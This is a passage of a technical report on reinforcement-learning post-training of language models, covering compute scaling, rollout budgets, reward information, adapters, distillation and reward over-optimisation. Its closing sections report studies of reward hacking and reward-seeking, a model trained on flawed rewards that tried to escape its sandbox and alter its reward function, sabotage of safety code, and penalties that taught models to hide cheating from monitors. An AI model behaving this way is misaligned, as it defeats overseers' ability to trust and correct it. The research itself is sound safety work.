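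| 10,909 | 50% | 44.8% |
| 25,000 | 80% | 56.7% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 61.7% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 63.6% |
| 200,000 | 99% | 64.2% |

The second 50,000 hours add 1.9 points, and another 100,000 would add only 0.6. Once compute is far above C_mid, each doubling cuts the remaining distance to the ceiling by a factor of about three.

To test the curve, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained for another 50,000. The pass rate closely followed the prediction, but the policy had already made nearly all of its gain by the halfway point, so the test mainly confirmed the level at which progress would stop. This was still useful because a power law, the usual form for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same data. In a harder test, the researchers used the first 16,000 GPU-hours of training Llama 4 Scout, which activates 17 billion parameters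 per token, to predict the results at 45,000. This prediction also held.

The curve can keep a team from choosing a method just because it does well early. Khatri and colleagues compared answers limited to about 14,000 tokens with answers of up to 32,000. The shorter limit had a ceiling of 61.0% and a C_mid of 2,542 GPU-hours, while the longer one had a ceiling of 64.5% and a C_mid of 11,272. If both runs start at 25%, the fitted curves put the shorter limit ahead by 59% to 43% after 10,000 GPU-hours, and the longer limit overtakes it only after about 37,000.

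Larger batches also slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model, Scout, progressed faster at first and had a higher ceiling. Its fitted ceiling was 0.71, and it surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

The curve describes only runs that remain stable. The researchers' first recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers exceeded the length limit. Their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. A forecast made before such a failure would have been wrong, so the researchers recommend monitoring the share of answers that hit the limit. The curve also excludes roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, because early progress is often erratic. Its ceiling applies only to one model, one recipe and one set of problems, so a developer cannot use it to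 predict what better data would achieve.

### Dividing a budget among prompts, rollouts and updates

Once a developer has settled on a budget, it can go toward more prompts in each batch, more rollouts for each prompt, or more updates. Cheng and colleagues studied this choice in experiments that took about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. They measured the budget in rollouts:

total rollouts = prompts per batch × rollouts per prompt × updates

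With 32 prompts per batch, about a million rollouts are enough for 4,096 updates with 8 rollouts per prompt, or for 64 updates with 512 rollouts per prompt.

The best number of rollouts per prompt rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. With 8 rollouts, the policy improved quickly but soon stopped. With larger groups, it improved more slowly at first but for longer. On problems the model could solve 30% to 60% of the time before this training, 512 rollouts worked best at the largest budgets, and larger groups, up to 2,048, gave no further benefit. On hard problems the best number levelled off earlier, and 512 gave a worse final result than smaller groups.

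Hard problems call for smaller groups of rollouts, even though successes are rare. Cheng and colleagues explain that very large groups use much of the compute budget on problems the model never solves, while smaller groups allow more updates on problems it has begun to solve.

On the easier set, extra rollouts mainly raised the share of problems that the policy solved in all four attempts, while on the hard set they raised the share that it solved at least once. A developer who wants reliability should therefore divide the same budget differently from one who wants to find any solution.

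In a simple theoretical model where problems do not affect one another, more updates work better than more rollouts. In real training, however, an update that helps with one problem can make the policy worse at another. Even on the easier set, some problems ended with a pass rate near zero. Larger groups spread the improvement more evenly, which Cheng and colleagues think is why they do better than the simple model predicts.

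Changing the number of prompts per batch moved the validation reward by about 2% on both sets, while changing the number of rollouts per prompt moved it by 9% on the easier set and about 3% on the hard set. Cheng and colleagues advise choosing the number of rollouts according to the compute budget, using the smallest number of prompts that keeps training stable, and using the remaining compute for updates. They also scale the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, with the square root of the batch size, so a batch eight times as large gets a learning rate 2.8 times as high.

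Khatri and colleagues found that the split between prompts and rollouts made little difference, but they compared only 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts per prompt, and they reduced the number of prompts to keep the batch the same size. Cheng and colleagues tried up to 2,048 rollouts per prompt, and much of the benefit they found came from using more than 32. The two results are compatible if the split matters little at ordinary batch sizes and becomes important only with a much larger budget.

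The best number of rollouts per prompt also depends on the data. With only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, performance on new problems peaked at 256 rollouts, and 512 led to overfitting. The pattern held for two other models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the best numbers differed. A developer can use the rule that larger budgets call for more rollouts, but needs a few trial runs to find the right number.

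### The cost of experiments

Such trial runs can cost more than the training run they prepare for. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
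| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research compute, Z.ai about $7.10 and MiniMax about $3.40. This other spending includes small-scale experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they published when they went public, but the costs of the final runs are estimates. The final runs' share of MiniMax's total is especially uncertain because much of it comes from Hailuo, a family of video models. Leaving out the cost of training Hailuo lowers the share to 12.2%, which is too low because the total still includes research on video.

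Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share is not. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

Their figures cover pretraining as well as fine-tuning, so they do not show how much experimentation reinforcement learning needs. But experiments can take up most of the compute in reinforcement learning research too. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all, about a quarter of them on their longest run. They tested most design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, then checked the combined recipe by removing one choice at a time, at 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Forecasting a long run from a short one reduces the compute needed for experiments, because a developer can drop a poor method early.

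Including the cost of experiments also changes the comparison between data and compute. Zhu and Kang calculated a break-even price of $3.57 per data point for MiniMax-M1, assuming a compute cost of $500,000. If that amount were 22.6% of the model's full compute cost, in line with the company-wide share, the full cost would be about $2.2 million and the break-even price would rise to about $16.

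## How much a single reward can teach

Rollouts now often run to thousands of tokens, and each one usually gets a single reward. Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that reinforcement learning therefore gives a model far less information per unit of compute than pretraining does. His arithmetic is broadly right, but it only sets an upper limit on how much information about the task a reward can provide, and a pretrained model may need very little of that information to improve.

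### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A predictable answer carries less. If the policy passes with probability p, a pass/fail reward carries on average:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit of information on average, when the pass rate is one half. At a pass rate of 1%, failure is almost certain in advance, so the average falls to 0.08 bits. Over a 10,000-token rollout, the reward provides at most 0.0001 bits per token on average, and about 0.000008 if the pass rate is 1%.

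In pretraining, the text supplies a correct answer at every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, which is Ord's upper limit on the information per token at the start of training. Later, when the model can predict most tokens fairly well, Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits per token. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of text provide about 30,000 times the one-bit limit for a single reward on a rollout of the same length. For an agent task that takes a million tokens, the ratio is about 3 million.

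Ord checks the figure of 3 bits per token by dividing the storage in GPT-4's weights, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by some 10¹³ training tokens. This assumes every stored bit holds something learned. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, cites earlier research in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept only about 0.2 bits per token, and the gap for a 10,000-token rollout would still be 2,000-fold.

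A reward can carry less information than a supervised label even when the whole answer is one token, so rollout length is only part of the problem. Supervised training shows the model the right token, which carries −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p, whereas reinforcement learning shows only whether the model's guess was right.

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the right token | Average bits from a pass/fail reward |
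|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute, a model that starts with a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 spends most of its training getting almost no information from each reward. This is a good reason to start from a model that sometimes succeeds, and to choose problems it solves about half the time.

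### What the count leaves out

At a pass rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure only 0.014. The average of 0.08 bits per rollout already includes the successes, so the large amount of information in each one doesn't raise the limit. About four-fifths of the information comes from the one rollout in a hundred that passes. An expert could give the model a successful rollout directly, whereas the policy has to generate about 100 rollouts to find one, and most small groups of rollouts will contain no success.

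A stronger reply is that the one-bit limit applies to information about the reward function. Thinking Machines derive the limit from the policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient of a rollout's log-probability by the rollout's advantage. The gradient of the log-probability depends only on the policy and what it sampled. Only the advantage depends on the reward function, so an update can contain no more information about that function than the advantage does, however many weights it changes. Thinking Machines note that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. An algorithm that also learned to predict its surroundings, such as the output of a command, could learn much more from each rollout.

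The reward carries information only about success at the task, whereas much of the information in pretraining data concerns other things, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment (Ord's example). *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters. Over many rollouts, features that help the policy pass correlate with high rewards, so their effects on the weights add up. Irrelevant features appear in both passes and failures, so their effects tend to cancel. SFT doesn't separate relevant features from irrelevant ones in this way, so a model that learns a demonstrator's method also has to learn the demonstrator's turns of phrase.

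A training signal at every token can make a model worse. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) reports that running SFT on Qwen3-32B with its own answers lowered its instruction-following score at every practical learning rate, even though the average update from such answers should be zero. The paper suggests that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model, and the remaining samples then no longer come from its current distribution.

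*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) found that training a base model to predict the saved rollouts of an RL run can recover the abilities the run produced. In effect, the model learns to imitate the average of the policies that wrote the rollouts. This suggests that the reward's precision isn't the whole explanation, because if it were, next-token training on the rollouts should work badly. The result shows that SFT can install what RL has found, but not that SFT could have found it, because the rewards had already shaped the rollouts.

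A pretrained model may also need little information to select an ability it already has. Choosing one of 1,000 approaches takes 10 bits. For a yes/no oracle, the target distribution q* lies −log₂ R bits from the reference model, or 6.6 bits for a prompt with a 1% pass rate. If one habit, such as checking the result, helps on thousands of prompts, the policy needs to learn it only once. Learning facts is different from selecting an ability. Thinking Machines taught Qwen3-8B about the company's internal documents by training it on the documents themselves, which raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 43%.

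On-policy samples also concentrate the training on the model's own errors, which human-written examples may never contain.

Ord accepts that a higher limit does not guarantee more learning, and suggests that the shortage of information will make models narrower, with great depth on the trained tasks and fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's o3 far outscored GPT-4o on a broad index of benchmarks although their pretraining losses were almost the same, but the developers may have trained o3 on tasks similar to the benchmarks. Models trained on checkable constraints got better at following unseen constraints but often gave worse answers overall.

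In a separate essay, Ord argued that OpenAI's charts of o1's results suggested reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more compute at answer time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better algorithms and training tasks have probably improved the returns since. It cites a smaller experiment in which an improved recipe gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in compute. The bit count does not rule out such progress, since an algorithm may waste most of the information it receives.

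### Evidence from low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. Leaving out a scaling factor:

W′ = W + BA

B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their shared dimension is the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million weights, while a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192. If rewards supply little information, a small adapter should be able to store all of it.

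In Thinking Machines' experiments on mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B, training rank-1 adapters with reinforcement learning worked as well as training all the weights. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so its rewards could provide at most 320,000 bits, while the adapter had 3 million parameters. In supervised training, however, low-rank adapters did worse than full fine-tuning once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

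Morris and colleagues went much smaller. Their TinyLoRA trains a few numbers that set the strength of fixed random changes to the model's matrices. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the school problems in GSM8K:

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after GRPO | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits. Training made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four answers per problem in each pass, so the policy received 90,000 rewards. Each reward could carry at most one bit, so the final change to the policy could hold less than 0.3% of the bits the rewards could carry. On this task, the one-bit limit was evidently not what held the policy back.

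The 15-point gain probably overstates how much a model can learn by training 13 parameters. In the paper's other experiments, the same model scores 88% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, so part of the gain may come from adapting to the test's format. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems, and Llama models needed more parameters to reach the same accuracy. The result is still impressive on a wider set of six tests, where training 196 parameters raised the average from 40.3 to 53.2, compared with 55.2 for full fine-tuning.

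These experiments measure the size of the final change, which can be tiny even when it is hard to find. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, separated the search from its result by training an ordinary LoRA teacher with reinforcement learning, then distilling it into a TinyLoRA student. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance, and its weight change was on average 14,796 times more compressible. On mathematics, distillation earned 10% higher rewards than training the tiny adapter directly with reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. The search apparently benefits from more trainable parameters than are needed to represent the final change.

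Other results make rank 1 look less safe as a default. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) compared more than 12 kinds of adapter and found that rank-1 adapters and other extreme reductions in trainable parameters severely limited reasoning. In *SRPO* (2026), which tests a related training method on 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, adapters of rank 64 and 128 trailed full fine-tuning by about 1 to 4 points. More parameters can also hurt. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that GRPO training was stable across low ranks but collapsed abruptly at high rank, and that larger batches and groups did not prevent the collapse.

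LoRA saves more memory than computation. For an 8-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning needs 128 GB, whereas LoRA needs 16 GB for the frozen weights and less than 1 GB to train an adapter with 52 million parameters. But the policy still has to generate every rollout, and a training pass takes about two-thirds of the usual operations. For GRPO without a reference model, the total falls only from 8N to about 6N operations per token.

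### Rewards for parts of an answer

A more detailed reward raises the limit. A score with 11 equally likely levels carries up to 3.5 bits. Ord notes that a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an agent trained with partial credit on 363 long tasks. Its reward was the fraction of criteria met, plus some credit for effort at low scores. In a trial with four attempts per task, the agent fully passed at least once on 16.8% of tasks but earned some reward on 82.7%. An earlier version of the reward gave credit for partial stretches of work along the way, but the researchers dropped it because the agent learned to collect those rewards instead of finishing the task.

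Rewards within an answer also indicate where it went wrong. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text and scored the most toxic of four outputs for each prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per output, and 0.081 after training with a reward after each sentence. The sentence rewards also lowered toxicity in fewer training steps. They add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from a constant, so the improvement must have come from their placement.

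More detailed feedback doesn't have to take labellers more time. In the question-answering experiment, they spent about six minutes per question whether they marked errors or compared whole answers, while writing a full answer takes about fifteen. On 200 test questions, labellers rated answers from the model trained on marked errors more complete than those from the model trained on comparisons 19.5% of the time, and less complete 9.5% of the time. They also preferred its answers overall, by 30.5% to 24.5%, but a gap that small could easily be chance.

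### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores the student's own answers, takes this approach down to single tokens. The advantage of each token is:

A = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Each token's advantage is the log ratio from the KL penalty with its sign reversed and the teacher in place of the reference model, so Thinking Machines could add the method to existing reinforcement-learning code by changing one line. A token gets an advantage of −2.3 if the student gave it a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, and +0.69 if the student gave it 0.4 and the teacher 0.8. The teacher can score an answer before the student finishes it.

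In one published example, a question asks how many ice cubes are in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores were lowest at the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed naturally from the text before it. GRPO would have given every token in the response the same negative advantage.

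Published savings vary widely with the teacher. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison, counting every operation in training. The table shows two of its results and three from the Thinking Machines essay. The first of those three comes from the developers of Qwen3.

| Task and teacher | Alternative | On-policy distillation |
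|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), Qwen3 | Reinforcement learning: 67.6%, 17,920 GPU-hours | 74.4%, 1,800 GPU-hours |
| AIME 2024, from 60% to 70%, Qwen3-8B teacher | More SFT: about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, extrapolated | 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, counted as if the teacher had 32 billion parameters |
| Mathematics, teacher is the student after reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning: 70 updates | Under 10 updates, with 50 to 100 times less compute |
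| Mathematics, teacher is the student after GRPO | GRPO: 33.9%, 1.0 × 10¹⁹ operations | Same accuracy, 2 × 10¹⁷ operations |
| Programming, outside 8B teacher | GRPO: 46.4%, 6 × 10¹⁷ operations | 36.7%, 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations |

In the third and fourth rows, reinforcement learning had already produced the teacher, so these results measure how efficiently a student can copy a strategy once a search has found it. Thinking Machines similarly conclude that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to finding good strategies, and comparatively little to teaching them to the model.

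Liu and colleagues found that GRPO usually reached higher accuracy than distillation from an outside teacher for the same compute. Part of the reason is that running the teacher takes compute too. In their setup, GRPO takes 10 operations per student parameter for each generated token, and distillation adds 2 per teacher parameter. A 32-billion-parameter teacher therefore raises the compute for training a 4-billion-parameter student from 40 to 104 billion operations per token. Students of outside teachers also tended to write longer and longer answers until they reached the length limit.

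GRPO beat distillation on similar test problems even when the training problems were ones that the student had failed in all 32 attempts and the teacher usually solved. The bit count predicts the opposite. GRPO possibly won because failing 32 times doesn't mean that the student's pass rate is zero. A student with a 1% pass rate fails all 32 attempts 72% of the time, so GRPO could still find some successes. Distillation from an outside teacher beat GRPO at equal compute only on mathematics with one rollout per prompt.

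The number of tokens also overstates how much information a teacher's scores contain. In *DIAL-OPD* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student reached 38.4% after training on a random 80% of its tokens, but only 30.2% after training on all of them. A 4-billion-parameter student did almost as well with a tenth of its tokens as with all of them. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) offers a reason: different points in a rollout can require nearly the same change to the weights, and some of the other changes are specific to that rollout.

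Outside teachers sometimes give better results. In *SRPO*, an 8-billion-parameter model taught by Qwen3-32B beat the same model trained with GRPO on all four agent and programming tests. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored 57.3% against 51.2%. The comparison uses final scores, so it is little evidence of which method is more cost-effective.

### When no teacher is suitable

A developer at the frontier may have no stronger model to use as a teacher. If one exists, it may be available only through a service that hides its token probabilities, or it may divide text into tokens differently from the student. Distillation can still fail with a strong, accessible teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the teacher must reason in a way compatible with the student's and have abilities the student has not already encountered in training. A larger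 model from the same family may lack such new abilities.

Liu and colleagues found some support for the first. At the start of training, they measured how many of the student's 16 most likely next tokens were also among the teacher's. When the overlap was greater, the student came closer to its teacher's accuracy. A developer can run this check before starting the distillation, although the researchers tested it with only one student model.

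A developer without a suitable teacher has to train one with reinforcement learning. Distilling that teacher into a student is wasteful for a single skill, because the teacher is already the model the developer wanted. It makes sense for several skills, which helps explain why DeepSeek and Kimi train separate specialists first. Liu and colleagues trained one specialist in mathematics and another in programming, then distilled both into a single student using 5.2% as much compute as the specialists had taken. Training and distillation together took 42% fewer operations than GRPO needed to reach the same performance on both subjects together. With four subjects, they took 32% fewer.

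Distillation from an older copy of a model can also help the model recover skills it has lost. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, the model's IFEval score fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised it to 83%, and the score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

Once a teacher exists, developers can reduce training compute further by computing its scores in advance. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports results comparable to the online method's while using 11.5 times fewer training GPU-hours on mathematics and 10.6 times fewer on search tasks.

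## Reward errors and the cost of preventing them

A more detailed reward speeds up learning, but the policy also learns the reward's mistakes faster. Every practical reward function overrates some bad outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely whether or not their scores are correct. Underrating a good answer usually does less damage because the policy can often learn another one, while a single overrated answer can come to make up most of the policy's outputs.

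### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose a model can give three answers. The oracle rates a dull answer 0, a good one 1 and a nonsensical one −2. The reward function gives the first two the same scores but gives the nonsense a 2. The reference model writes nonsense only once in 1,000 attempts, so people comparing its outputs would rarely have seen any. The table shows the target distribution, in which each output's probability is proportional to ρ exp(r/β).

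| β | Dull | Good | Nonsense | Average reward | Average oracle rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 69.9% | 30.0% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 45.9% | 53.6% | 0.5% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 23.5% | 74.6% | 1.8% | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 3.5% | 81.7% | 14.9% | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 66.2% | 32.8% | 1.32 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 1.99 | −1.96 |

The average reward rises in every row. The oracle's rating peaks between β = 0.5 and β = 0.25, then falls sharply. Testing the reward function on pairs of the reference model's outputs would hardly have revealed the problem, because the function ranks more than 99% of those pairs correctly.

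Stiennon and colleagues observed the same rise and fall with human judges. They trained several summarisation policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using different values of β, and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers' preference fell increasingly far below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' judgments. The most heavily optimised policies were very far from the SFT model, and one reached a KL of 250.

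### Formulas for the rise and fall

Mapping this curve in detail would take a very large number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model as the oracle. This "gold" reward model was the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers, always labelling the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

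With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

R is the gain over the starting policy. The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. A larger a means faster gains, and a larger b means they run out sooner.

For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, which is a KL of 4 nats and takes about 150 samples. The gain is 1.00 at that point, but only 0.66 with 60,000 samples, where the KL is 10 nats. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when d = e^(a/b − 1) = 4.5, a KL of 20 nats, and falls to 0.79 by 100 nats.

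Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000, and the prediction held. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the starting point, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

Larger reward models delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while a hardly changed. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as much data improved results substantially, but repeating the same data four times did not.

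A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score. Both peaked at almost the same KL, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised a reward.

Gao and colleagues attribute the shape of the curves to two kinds of error. One is random noise in the scores. If a reward is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then:

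expected gain in quality = gain in reward × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When noise and true quality have equal variances, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better. This noise makes progress slower than it looks but cannot make quality fall, so the fall must come mainly from outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as the nonsense in the table. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores long after extra length has stopped helping.

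The experiment omits labeller error, since the gold model's labels were correct by definition. The proxies were also the same kind of network as the gold model, so they may have matched its judgments more closely than they would match people's. Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas may fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate their reward model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the formulas to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, and this is the shape of Gao's best-of-n formula. The result supports a rise and fall that depends on d, but doesn't show which formula is right.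 Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### Models that side with their grader

A policy can exploit a faulty reward without any notion of being graded. For example, it may repeat keywords because such answers scored well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by contrast, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that pursues the intended task behave identically whenever the grader is right.

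They separated the two by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents saying that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training.

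| Stage of reinforcement learning | Broke promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Other tests used arbitrary programming habits, such as a preference for double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models followed the grader more as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other, so it is unlikely that the later models had simply become more suggestible.

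Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to exploit its reward by cheating on tests increased its average shift toward the grader's supposed preference from 33 points to 86.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, which probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, but it is still evidence that verifiable rewards do not always produce reward-seeking.

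Anthropic deliberately trained a model on flawed rewards to see how they would affect its behavior. It used 80 of its own training environments where it had found cheating or judged it possible. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026), in simulations the resulting model tried to escape its sandbox, attack other companies' systems and alter its own reward function. Before this training, the model did not behave as dangerously.

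The model was no worse than the ordinary one on tasks that involved no hacking or grading, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, but it could comply with such requests if it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and a grader was plainly visible. An earlier Anthropic experiment found wider effects. A model that learned to cheat at programming also sabotaged code for safety research, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The usual training on human feedback made it behave well in chat but not in programming.

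The newest models cheat less often. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security company, on 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while models from several other developers cheated at least 10% of the time. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent chances to cheat each day would cheat at least once on 55% of days.

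### Why unrewarded traits spread

A trait can spread without earning any reward, provided that it tends to appear in outputs that do. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, suppose an update multiplies the probability of each output by a factor w. With z equal to 1 for outputs that have the trait and 0 for the rest:

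change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, z) / average w

Suppose 10% of a policy's answers sound very confident, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.3 on average relative to the others. Dividing the covariance, 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027, by the average factor, 1.03, gives a rise of 2.6 percentage points in the share of confident answers, to 12.6%. Ten such updates would raise it to about 60%. This can happen even if confidence caused none of the success, since it may only have been more common in answers to easy questions. In Soubki and colleagues' experiments with GRPO, estimates from the equation closely tracked the measured changes.

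Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if a developer divides a million rollouts evenly among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be useful in 100,000 rollouts. With 1,000 environments, it can be useful in only 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards can be useful in all million rollouts in both cases.

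This is a problem for developers because variety also helps a model follow kinds of instructions it has never seen. Adding environments is therefore not a reliable fix for reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues make the related point that if a reward-seeking model correctly predicts what each new grader will reward, training has nothing to penalise.

### Penalties that teach concealment

An obvious response to cheating is to detect it and subtract from the reward, but such a penalty can reach the wrong text. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The run did not contribute to Gemini 4 Argon or any other released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

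During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's output, while features of its solutions that indicate cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of cheats rose in line with those features, the number of unmentioned cheats roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheats about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions.

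The wasted computation was probably minor. More seriously, a developer who watched only the model's reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Penalising the right text can have a similar effect. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out that penalising detected cheats leaves undetected ones as the most rewarding option. Their method, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from detected cheats to a separate set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. This also removed some cheats that the monitor had missed, presumably because both kinds relied on the same weights. The method needs a monitor and some extra weights, and the researchers tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

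Changing the instructions takes less work. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced its wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings increased it. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to associate cheating with deception or sabotage. The model still cheats, so the developer still has to fix the reward.

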